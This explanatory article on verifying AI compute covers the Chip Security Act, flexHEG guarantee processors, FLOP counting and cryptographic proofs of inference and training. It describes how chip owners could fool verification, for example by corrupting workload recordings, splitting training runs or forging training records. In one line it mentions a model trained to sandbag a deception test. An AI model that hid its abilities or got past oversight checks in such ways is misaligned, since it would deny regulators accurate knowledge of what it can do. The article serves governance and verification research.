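"Untested" is fair if it refers to checking large numbers of chips whose owners want to deceive the checker. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, since the committee's version allows inspections instead of signals. Some critics argued that the original 180 days was too short because major chip redesigns take two or three years. That objection has less force against a location check that runs in firmware, and the June amendment does not require new hardware for location checks. The industry's commercial objection, that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location, is stronger.

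Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening and that the long supply chain had "sources of leakages" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). His testimony didn't commit Nvidia to any particular solution.

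### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has its best chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add the Act to the bill, along with two other measures aimed at China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

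The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three export measures in the bill and reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The House had not yet voted, and the negotiators may have changed the terms of the June amendment.

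The other measures address some of what a location check would miss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This requirement could cover the Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia, but the licence is a legal permission for a person or company, and the chip would still run without it.

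Foster still wants a licence that the hardware checks. In the November interview, Foster announced plans to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified operating licence before they could connect.

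## A second processor that checks the AI chip's work

An operating licence limits how much a chip computes, whatever the computation is for. Enforcing a rule against training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP requires checking the computation itself, on thousands of chips at once, in a way that the chips' owner cannot falsify. David Dalrymple proposed doing this with a small extra processor beside each AI chip. Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann developed the idea, which they call flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the work.

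A flexHEG device has two parts. The guarantee processor reads data going into and out of the AI chip and signs statements about it. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory, so that the owner cannot tamper with them unnoticed. The device is "flexible" because authorized parties can update the guarantee processor's software, so the same device could count FLOP one year and require a safety test the next.

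The AI chip could in principle check itself, but its design is secret and its manufacturer builds it for speed. A guarantee processor could be much simpler, and its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets, so a rival country's engineers could examine it. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. That is about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, which is enough for spot checks.

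### What the processor can read

The guarantee processor could draw on five kinds of data. The most detailed are not always the hardest to falsify.

| Data | What it could show | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's memory | The model's weights, its design and the data it is processing | Very informative, but an owner might falsify readings that pass through other components |
| Instructions | Which operations the host computer requested | Reliable only if the AI chip does what the instructions say |
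| Network traffic | How chips share a large job | Strong if the processor sits on the route itself, but it misses work that stays inside one chip |
| Performance counters | Operations completed and memory used | Only as reliable as the AI chip that produces them |
| Power use | Roughly what kind of work is under way | Hard to falsify without physical changes, but imprecise |

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several of these, because a cheating owner would then have to keep them all consistent. For example, power readings near the chip's maximum would reveal a problem if the instructions indicated that it was nearly idle.

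The experimental evidence concerns power draw. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures it at high resolution, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that such a device could use. Earlier experiments taught a classifier to recognise training from examples. Kimpson instead recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, and flagged any current that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

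One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held, 16,000 GPUs would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters (weights). The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the owner corrupts this recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and raise no alarm.

### Sending everything through the guarantee processor

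A processor that monitors the AI chip from outside the data path depends on the readings it receives. Petrie and Aarne's stronger design, the interlock, puts the processor on the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it receives the same data the chip uses and can stop the flow. The interlock can also treat the AI chip as a black box, so one design might work with chips from several manufacturers.

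The interlock also controls which chips can work together. Before a job starts, the owner declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, creates a secret session key and sends each of those chips an encrypted copy of it. It then encrypts everything that leaves its own chip, so only the listed chips can read it. A company that claimed to have sixteen separate clusters of 1,000 chips could not secretly join them into one.

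Encryption takes work, and the closer the interlock is to the chip's core, the more data it has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. For the links between GPUs in the same server, which carry 900 billion bytes a second on an H100, the share of the chip's peak computing rate is

900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, while encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take only 0.5%. Only the network connection stays within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think operators would ordinarily accept, though dedicated circuits might reduce both figures.

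That connection leads to the network card, which links a server to the rest of the data centre. They consider this card the most promising part. Modern cards already contain processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon uses its own cards instead of standard ones. A third party could therefore build a guarantee processor into a card without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its GPUs, but large cloud companies have custom networks that would be costly to change.

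A network card can monitor the traffic between servers, which makes it useful for checking large training runs. It could monitor much less if someone ran Kimi K3 on a single eight-GPU server, because the GPUs would exchange most of their data without using the card. The card can also read GPU memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings, and as of 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing blocked the card from reading that memory.

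### Four ways to check a workload

Once the guarantee processor has data, the simplest way to decide whether the work was allowed is to have people check it. The processor takes snapshots of the AI chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. Later, the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots, the program and the data. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the hashes and that the program leads from one snapshot to the next. This takes skilled engineers a long time and shows them the developer's secrets. The developer could instead keep the logs sealed unless something goes wrong, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

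With automatic scanning, the guarantee processor runs a workload classifier like those described earlier, and the developer doesn't have to do anything unless a job is flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags a legitimate job, the developer may have to reveal the job to clear it. An owner who doesn't mind being caught can also keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. Cheating secretly is riskier, because the authority can improve the classifier later and run it on old logs.

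With a declared compute graph, the developer states every operation and the data that went into it, and the guarantee processor checks samples. Suppose the AI chip multiplies two tables of numbers, each 8,192 by 8,192. The full calculation takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but any single entry in the answer takes only about 16,000. If a share *p* of the entries is false, checking *k* random entries finds at least one false entry with probability

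1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 1% of the entries false, 300 checks would expose the fraud 95% of the time, for about 5 million operations.

A developer can declare the graph in advance if the steps are fixed. Many models choose their steps according to the data, so their developers would have to declare operations as they happen. This avoids Rice's theorem, because the processor only has to record what the program did and never has to predict what it might do. But it would produce a lot of data, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, so the processors would have to summarise the graph as they went. They consider this method the most valuable research goal, and it also needs the most research.

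An approved software framework restricts the job before it starts. Developers can use the chip only through a fixed set of functions, and if none of them updates a model's weights, nobody can train a model on the chip. This avoids many false alarms but forces developers to rewrite their programs. It is also the most direct way for a guarantee processor to refuse to run Kimi K3, because the function that loads a model could check its weights against a signed allow-list. That list would still have the faults of any allow-list.

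### Counting FLOP across thousands of chips

Petrie and Aarne work out one check in detail, the total computation behind a model. A common approximation for the FLOP needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust it takes about four operations more. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

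6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 63% of a 10^25 limit. Spread over 16,000 chips, it comes to about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP each.

The formula relies on numbers supplied by the developer, which could be false. Petrie and Aarne imagine a company that claims to use 20% of its data centre for training when it actually uses all of it. If the declared share corresponded to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure would be five times that, more than three times the limit. In their design, each guarantee processor therefore counts its own chip's operations, starting from zero when the chip powers on, and attaches the count to any data the chip sends.

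A single running total would go wrong as soon as results came back to a chip that had contributed to them. Each processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. When data arrives with another log attached, the processor compares the two logs and keeps the larger number for each chip:

new *L*(*i*) = max(own *L*(*i*), received *L*(*i*)).

The total is the sum of the entries. Here is an example with three chips, in units of 10^20 FLOP.

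| Step | Log on chip A | Log on chip B | Log on chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 4 units and sends the result to B and C | A 4 | A 4 | A 4 |
| B does 3 units, C does 2, and A does 1 more | A 5 | A 4, B 3 | A 4, C 2 |
| B and C send their results to A | A 5, B 3, C 2 | A 4, B 3 | A 4, C 2 |

Chip A's log now adds up to 10 units, the true total. If the chips had kept running totals instead, A would have added B's 7 and C's 6 to its own 5 and reached 18, counting its first 4 units three times. In real training the chips exchange results constantly, and the error would grow with every exchange. The separate entries take little space, about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

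The log does not cover computation done elsewhere, so data from outside the cluster could be ordinary text or contain the results of an earlier training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect the data and sign its hash, or that the device accept only data created some months earlier. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs together.

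Other gaps are harder to close. The count leaves out discarded work, such as failed attempts to generate artificial training examples. A developer could also train several networks separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system that no single chip would detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that splitting a system this way would weaken it, so a lower limit could partly compensate. That seems plausible, but it means the count is a better measure of a training run than of what the finished system can do.

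### From a count to a refusal

The same count can support four arrangements, which differ in who is restricted and who restricts them. The company with 16,000 chips and a limit of 10^25 FLOP can serve as an example.

- A verified claim lets the company show a regulator or a rival that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP, without giving the exact figure.
- Under a rule, the guarantee processors block any operation that would take the total past 10^25.
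- In a binding commitment, the company imposes that rule on its own chips for, say, six months. It cannot remove the rule early, and it can prove this to a competitor who promises to do the same.
- Discretionary approval requires a signed licence from an authority for a large run. The authority can consider facts that the chip has no access to, such as the result of an audit.

Binding commitments are the most original of these. They could allow two rivals to limit themselves without handing control to an outside body. Each rival would have to renew its commitment well before it expired, or the other would start preparing for it to lapse.

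Rules and licences expire, and a device then either locks or falls back on a "baseline ruleset", which might permit any work on a small cluster and particular models that authorities have signed as safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) goes further and describes a world just after a serious AI accident, where chips would block everything above a moderate amount of computation. Governments would add exceptions for approved work as they learned more.

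This is as close as flexHEG comes to hardware that runs only approved AI code. Kimi K3 would need a signature to run on a large cluster. But one server with eight Nvidia B300s has enough memory for the whole model, so a baseline that permitted any work on a single server would let it run there. A flexHEG device could also encrypt the weights of a model trained on it, so that only approved devices could run them. That might prevent a similar release in the future, but it wouldn't restrict Kimi K3, which has already been released.

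### How the rules change

A guarantee processor accepts new software only if it has enough valid signatures. The number required can depend on the change. Replacing the whole system might take a large majority of approvers, and adjusting a number within a preset range might take fewer. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every approver must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.

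If the devices only verify claims, owners can update when they like, because each signed statement identifies the rules it refers to. To enforce new rules on owners who would rather not update, Aarne and Petrie give each version a lifetime, for example three months, which the device measures with its own clock. The owner has to install the next version before the current one expires.

If the approvers disagreed, all the chips could stop at once. To prevent this, a majority could extend the current version's lifetime. But if an extension needed only a few signatures, a few approvers could secretly extend an older, laxer version for their own chips, and those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few approvers to threaten to stop everyone's chips by withholding theirs. Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies,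 all partial. A baseline ruleset would lower the stakes, but its designers could not reliably fix mistakes in it because nothing would force owners to install the fixes.

### Why people would still have to judge

In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would enforce agreed rules on its own and report nothing to anyone. The 2025 proposal drops this goal for early versions, mainly because a chip's measurements cannot reveal a user's intent. A search for a server's security holes is the same computation for the server's own staff as for a thief, who differ only in what they do with the results. Better measurements would help only if permitted and forbidden uses involved different computations.

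Nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a device to check, so Aarne and Petrie suggest narrower tests. A rule could require companies to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each model, or require a model to pass a test for deception before anyone may use it. The first requirement is easy to measure, but a company could meet it with useless supervision. The usefulness of the second depends on the test, and a developer might train a model to hide dangerous abilities by doing badly on a test for them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a very difficult open problem.

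A fully automatic system would also have to be almost flawless, with no serious mistakes in its rules, update process or enclosure. Nobody could reasonably believe that of a new technology, so early devices would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need to know where the devices are. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) divided feasibility into six smaller problems and acknowledged that not all were solved.

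These are good reasons, and they come from the people most committed to the idea. They leave flexHEG with the narrower job of establishing facts about computation and enforcing limits on quantities. An auditor, regulator or treaty body would still have to decide whether the work was acceptable.

### Trusting the second processor

Rival governments would have to trust the guarantee processor even if neither trusted the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and comparing randomly chosen processors with it under a microscope or scanner. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two of them give. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two hostile blocs, in which each supplies a processor and the device locks if their outputs differ. This would protect each bloc from the other's backdoors, but it would let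 either bloc stop the device by supplying a processor that gave a different output.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to avoid the problem. They cite a survey that found no single technique could assure a buyer that a capable adversary had not altered a chip during design or manufacture. They would instead place a device at the edge of the data centre to hash everything going in or out. Optical splitters would let both sides observe the hashes on their way to the inspector, who could later demand the data behind any of them.

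The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would make the results of secret work hard to smuggle out, but it could not directly detect the work or stop it. That may be a good trade-off for verifying a treaty, but a government that wants to prevent chips from running forbidden work still needs a processor close to the chip.

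### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is for guarantee processors built into AI chips, counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Manufacturers would need roughly one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs. Data from the research institute Epoch AI suggest that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. If work began in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in sales of new chips slowed.

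The same report sets a target of readiness for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using them for years. Built-in hardware could not meet that target even on the fastest estimate, but network cards and other parts that technicians can add to existing machines might. Petrie and Aarne thought these parts might be in use within two to four years if they were easy to integrate, which means 2027 at the earliest, counting from the report's publication in April 2025.

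They priced an independent development programme at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its separate projects add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system. The programme would cost little compared with a large data centre, so getting chip makers and data-centre operators to cooperate is probably harder than funding it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, offers a commercial reason for them to help, which is that data-centre companies could prove to customers that nobody had altered or sabotaged their work.

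In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026, Ansari judged that even trusted execution environments on AI chips needed further research before governments could rely on them for this purpose. Kimpson's experiment that November showed that one useful measurement works on one GPU. A flexHEG device would have to combine such measurements across thousands of GPUs, inside an enclosure that the GPUs' owner could not defeat.

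## Proofs that a computation was done correctly

FlexHEG devices, attestation reports and operating licences are only as trustworthy as the hardware they rely on. Verifiable computing is meant to remove that dependence. Whoever ran a computation (the prover) sends someone else (the verifier) evidence that the answer is right, and the verifier can check it with much less work than repeating the computation. Even a prover who owns the machine and tampers with every part of it should be unable to make a false answer pass.

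### How checking can be cheaper than doing

Most of an AI model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices *A* and *B* in the ordinary way takes 4,096^3, or about 69 billion, multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed answer *C*. The verifier picks a random column of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and tests whether

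*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes 4,096^2 multiplications, or about 17 million. The test does this three times, to find *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, so it takes about 50 million multiplications. Computing the full product takes nearly 1,400 times as many.

A correct answer always passes, while a false one can pass only by luck. For example, suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product *C* with 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) while *Cr* is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects the claim. If *r* is (1, 0), the test multiplies the false entry by zero and the claim passes.

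In general, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* contains some entry *d* that isn't zero, say in column *j*. The matching entry of *Dr* is *d* times *r*(*j*), plus terms that do not depend on *r*(*j*), so at most one value of *r*(*j*) can make it zero. If the verifier draws each number in *r* from *q* equally likely values, then

probability that a false answer passes ≤ 1/*q*.

If the random column contains only zeros and ones, the chance that a wrong result passes is at most 1/2 for one test and 1/2^*k* for *k* tests with fresh random columns. If each entry in the column can take two billion possible values, one test is usually enough. The spot checks that Petrie and Aarne propose for a guarantee processor take even less computation, but checking 300 random entries would almost certainly miss one false entry among millions.

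The verifier must keep *r* secret until the prover has committed to *C*, since a prover who knew *r* could construct a false *C* that passes the check. The arithmetic must also be exact, but AI chips round their results. The verifier needs all three matrices, which in a language model would mean seeing the weights and the user's data.

### From one product to a whole model

Cryptographic proofs extend this kind of check to an entire model, and some hide the weights. A company could use such a proof to show that a reply came from a particular model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the systems that do this.

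1. The company commits to the model. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains, and publishes the last one. It can no longer change the weights without changing that hash. Before hashing, it usually applies an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight alters much of the encoded file and a few random checks are likely to expose the change.
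2. It translates the model into equations. A matrix product becomes a set of sums. For functions that do not fit this form, such as exponentials, a table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the company must show that each pair it used is in the table.
3. It runs the model, records every intermediate value and computes a proof that these values satisfy the equations.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the published hash, the prompt and the reply.

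The equations use remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps the numbers small but can let errors through. If the prime were 7, a prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system whose prime is about 2.1 billion, with extra rules that keep both sides of every equation too small for this kind of error.

Much of the proof shows that a very long sum is correct. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check the sum without adding up the terms. For example, the prover might claim that the four numbers 3, 4, 5 and 10 add up to 22. The formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* + *y* + 4*xy* produces these numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

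1. The prover adds up the terms for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is *s*(*x*) = 7 + 8*x*. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 7 + 15 = 22.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5, and computes *s*(5) = 47. The prover sends *t*(*y*) = *g*(5, *y*) = 13 + 21*y*, and the verifier checks that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = 13 + 34 = 47.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 2, and checks that *t*(2) equals *g*(5, 2). Both are 55.

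A prover who claimed a total of 23 would have to send a different formula at the start, such as 8 + 7*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at *x* = 1. For any other value of *x*, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. At the end, the verifier compares the claim with a single value of *g*, which the prover must take from the data it committed to. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

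The prover can derive each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't need to be present to pick them. The prover would need an enormous number of attempts to steer the hash towards a convenient value. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that such a proof should have:

- Completeness means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts.
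- Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get it accepted, except with negligible probability. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error of about 1 in 2^103.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. This leak would not matter for Kimi K3, whose weights are public.

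### Proving what a model answered

In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would have taken more than 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once and handle much larger models.

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model, and suggests that proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives nearly the same range.

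| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A model with 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | — | — | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens | 4.4–7.9 MiB | — | — | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | 41–50 times | Solberg |
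| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | — | 71–93 times | Solberg and Song |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ. The Attestable figures come from the company's own blog, and FlashProve benefits from a model that uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. But all four systems ran on a single GPU, and Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing.

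By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. It hides the weights but does not check the random selection among likely tokens that most chatbots use. Sable proves a complete reply, including the random selection and the point where the model stopped.

Most of these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one AI companies normally run. Production models use rounded decimals, but the proofs require whole numbers, so the systems' designers build a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two other models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A company that wants its proofs to match its replies has to serve the whole-number version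 to its customers. Song objects that if a company served the ordinary version, the whole-number one would sometimes give a different answer, and the company would be unable to prove an honest reply.

Proving every reply is still impractical with a slowdown of 50 times, because a company that answers requests with 1,000 chips would need about 50,000 more. Random checks are more realistic. Suppose the company commits to a million replies and a verifier then picks 1,000 of them for proof. This adds about 5% to the company's computing, the overhead that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would accept if regulations demanded it. If the company had used an unapproved model for 1% of its replies, the chance that none of those replies would be among the 1,000 checked is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

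Other designs sample parts of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation of randomly chosen layers of a model, and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Song's system spot-checks what the company's GPUs actually did, including rounding. If at least half the work is false, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 2^−105. A company that made 2^64 attempts would still have at most about a 2^−41 chance of getting false work past the check. But Song's default settings guarantee nothing if less than half the work is false. Lowering that threshold to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105 for each of the three things the system checks.

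### Proving how a model was trained

A treaty that limits training needs evidence of where the weights came from, which is much harder to prove. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex, and each step depends on the one before. A proof must also cover how the chip calculates each adjustment to the weights.

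Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove that one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters was done correctly. VeriLoRA handles language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Xia and colleagues report that each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would therefore take 34 to 69 hours. At the same slowdown, proving a three-month training run on the chips that did the training would take almost 250 years.

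Intermediate values account for much of the computing resources a proof requires. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of them. The system can fit them on a GPU only by handling one layer at a time.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts a set of test texts. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. Proving this for a 13-billion-parameter model would take an estimated 131 seconds, based on separate measurements of the main operations. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. The proof could show that a model meets a measurable standard, but not whether its training stayed within a computation limit.

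### Rerunning a sample

An older way to verify training is to repeat parts of it, as in proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts if the resulting weights are close enough to that next copy.

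If a developer falsified 50 of 1,000 training intervals, rerunning 60 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time, using 6% of the computation that training took. If only one interval were false, the same check would miss it 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues later forged such training records with much less computation than real training, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists as an open problem how to detect data and programs designed to fool partial reruns.

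In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for treaties. The developer keeps a training transcript with enough information to reproduce the model, and the chips occasionally store a hash of the weights they hold. Inspectors check the transcript by rerunning parts of it, then compare each chip's hashes with the declared transcripts. A hash that matches none of them suggests an undeclared training run. If 10% of a company's chips were used for such a run, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them with 99% probability. The method still requires trusted hardware, because the owner must not be able to alter what the chips store.

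Rerunning a reply is easier than rerunning training, but the result may not match exactly even if nobody cheated, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. If a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and a single GPU may change the order when it handles several requests together. Solberg notes that the resulting difference can change one token of a reply and therefore every token after it.

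The verifier therefore has to allow for small differences without accepting output from a cheaper model. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower numerical precision and removing weights among the undisclosed changes that can subtly alter a model's answers. With a method called TOPLOC, the company stores a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as the model generates text. The verifier runs the same model on the finished text and checks that the numbers it gets are close to the fingerprint. It can process all the tokens together, which *TopLoc* (2025) found to be up to 100 times faster than generating them. According to the conference version, *TOPLOC*, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

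*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of the rerun. The company commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then picks a random number in the output, recalculates it from the values that fed into it, picks one of those values, and repeats the process back to the input. It traces a whole path because checks of isolated values could miss the difference between two models that differ noticeably only in their later layers. The company needs milliseconds instead of minutes to produce the proof, but the method is designed only to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one.

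The cheaper methods generally require the verifier to see more.

| Method | What the verifier has to see | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's published hash, the prompt, the reply and the proof | Cryptographic assurance about the exact computation |
| Proof without zero knowledge, such as Sable | The same, but many proofs together can reveal the weights | Cryptographic assurance about the exact computation |
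| Random paths through the model | Some of the weights and intermediate values | Statistical evidence against a very different model |
| Rerunning replies, as in TOPLOC | All the weights and the full prompt | Statistical evidence that allows for rounding |
| Proof-of-learning or a training transcript | Saved weights, training data and settings | Statistical evidence about the intervals rerun |

Song notes that customers of a company with secret weights cannot use TOPLOC, because they have neither the weights nor the company's hidden instructions to the model. Rival governments would face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests small clusters that both sides physically secure, where trusted machines could rerun the computations without revealing the weights. Trusted execution environments are another fast alternative to cryptographic proofs, but they also require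 trust in hardware.

### Declared and undeclared computation

A proof, like an attestation, covers only the work that a company chooses to show, so the company could provide a proof for every reply from an approved model while running Kimi K3 on its other chips. Unlike an attestation, a proof also doesn't identify the chip that did the work. Song says that a proof in that system shows that the company holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU produced it.

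*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds its framework around the distinction between declared and undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, they have to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Cryptographic proofs and reruns address the declared uses, but the undeclared ones require other evidence, such as power measurements, whistleblower reports and intelligence work.

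Accounting for known data centres is hard because chips rarely work at full speed. At their peak rate, 16,000 H100s could perform about 8.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. To check a declared total against this figure, an inspector would have to estimate what share of the peak the declared work could reach. An error of five percentage points in that estimate would leave 4.1 × 10^24 operations a month unexplained, or 41% of a 10^25 limit. The framework therefore lists better estimates of chip utilisation among its open research problems.

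Under an agreement to pause training, the proofs would have less to show, because all permitted work would be inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach, in which companies would show that monitored chips run only permitted models. Rerunning a sample of the work or using zero-knowledge proofs could check the replies that companies declare, but the agreement would still need measures against undeclared computation. Lui warns against relying on inference checks alone, because verifying training, though harder, would let some training continue.

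David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that verification tools are not ready and that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen. Proofs could become a restriction in this way, since a data centre could stay switched off until its owner agreed to provide them.

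A licensing authority could apply the same pressure to individual chips. It could renew a chip's licence only after receiving proofs that an approved model had produced the results in a random sample of the chip's work. Someone running an unapproved model such as Kimi K3 could not supply those proofs, so the licence would lapse.

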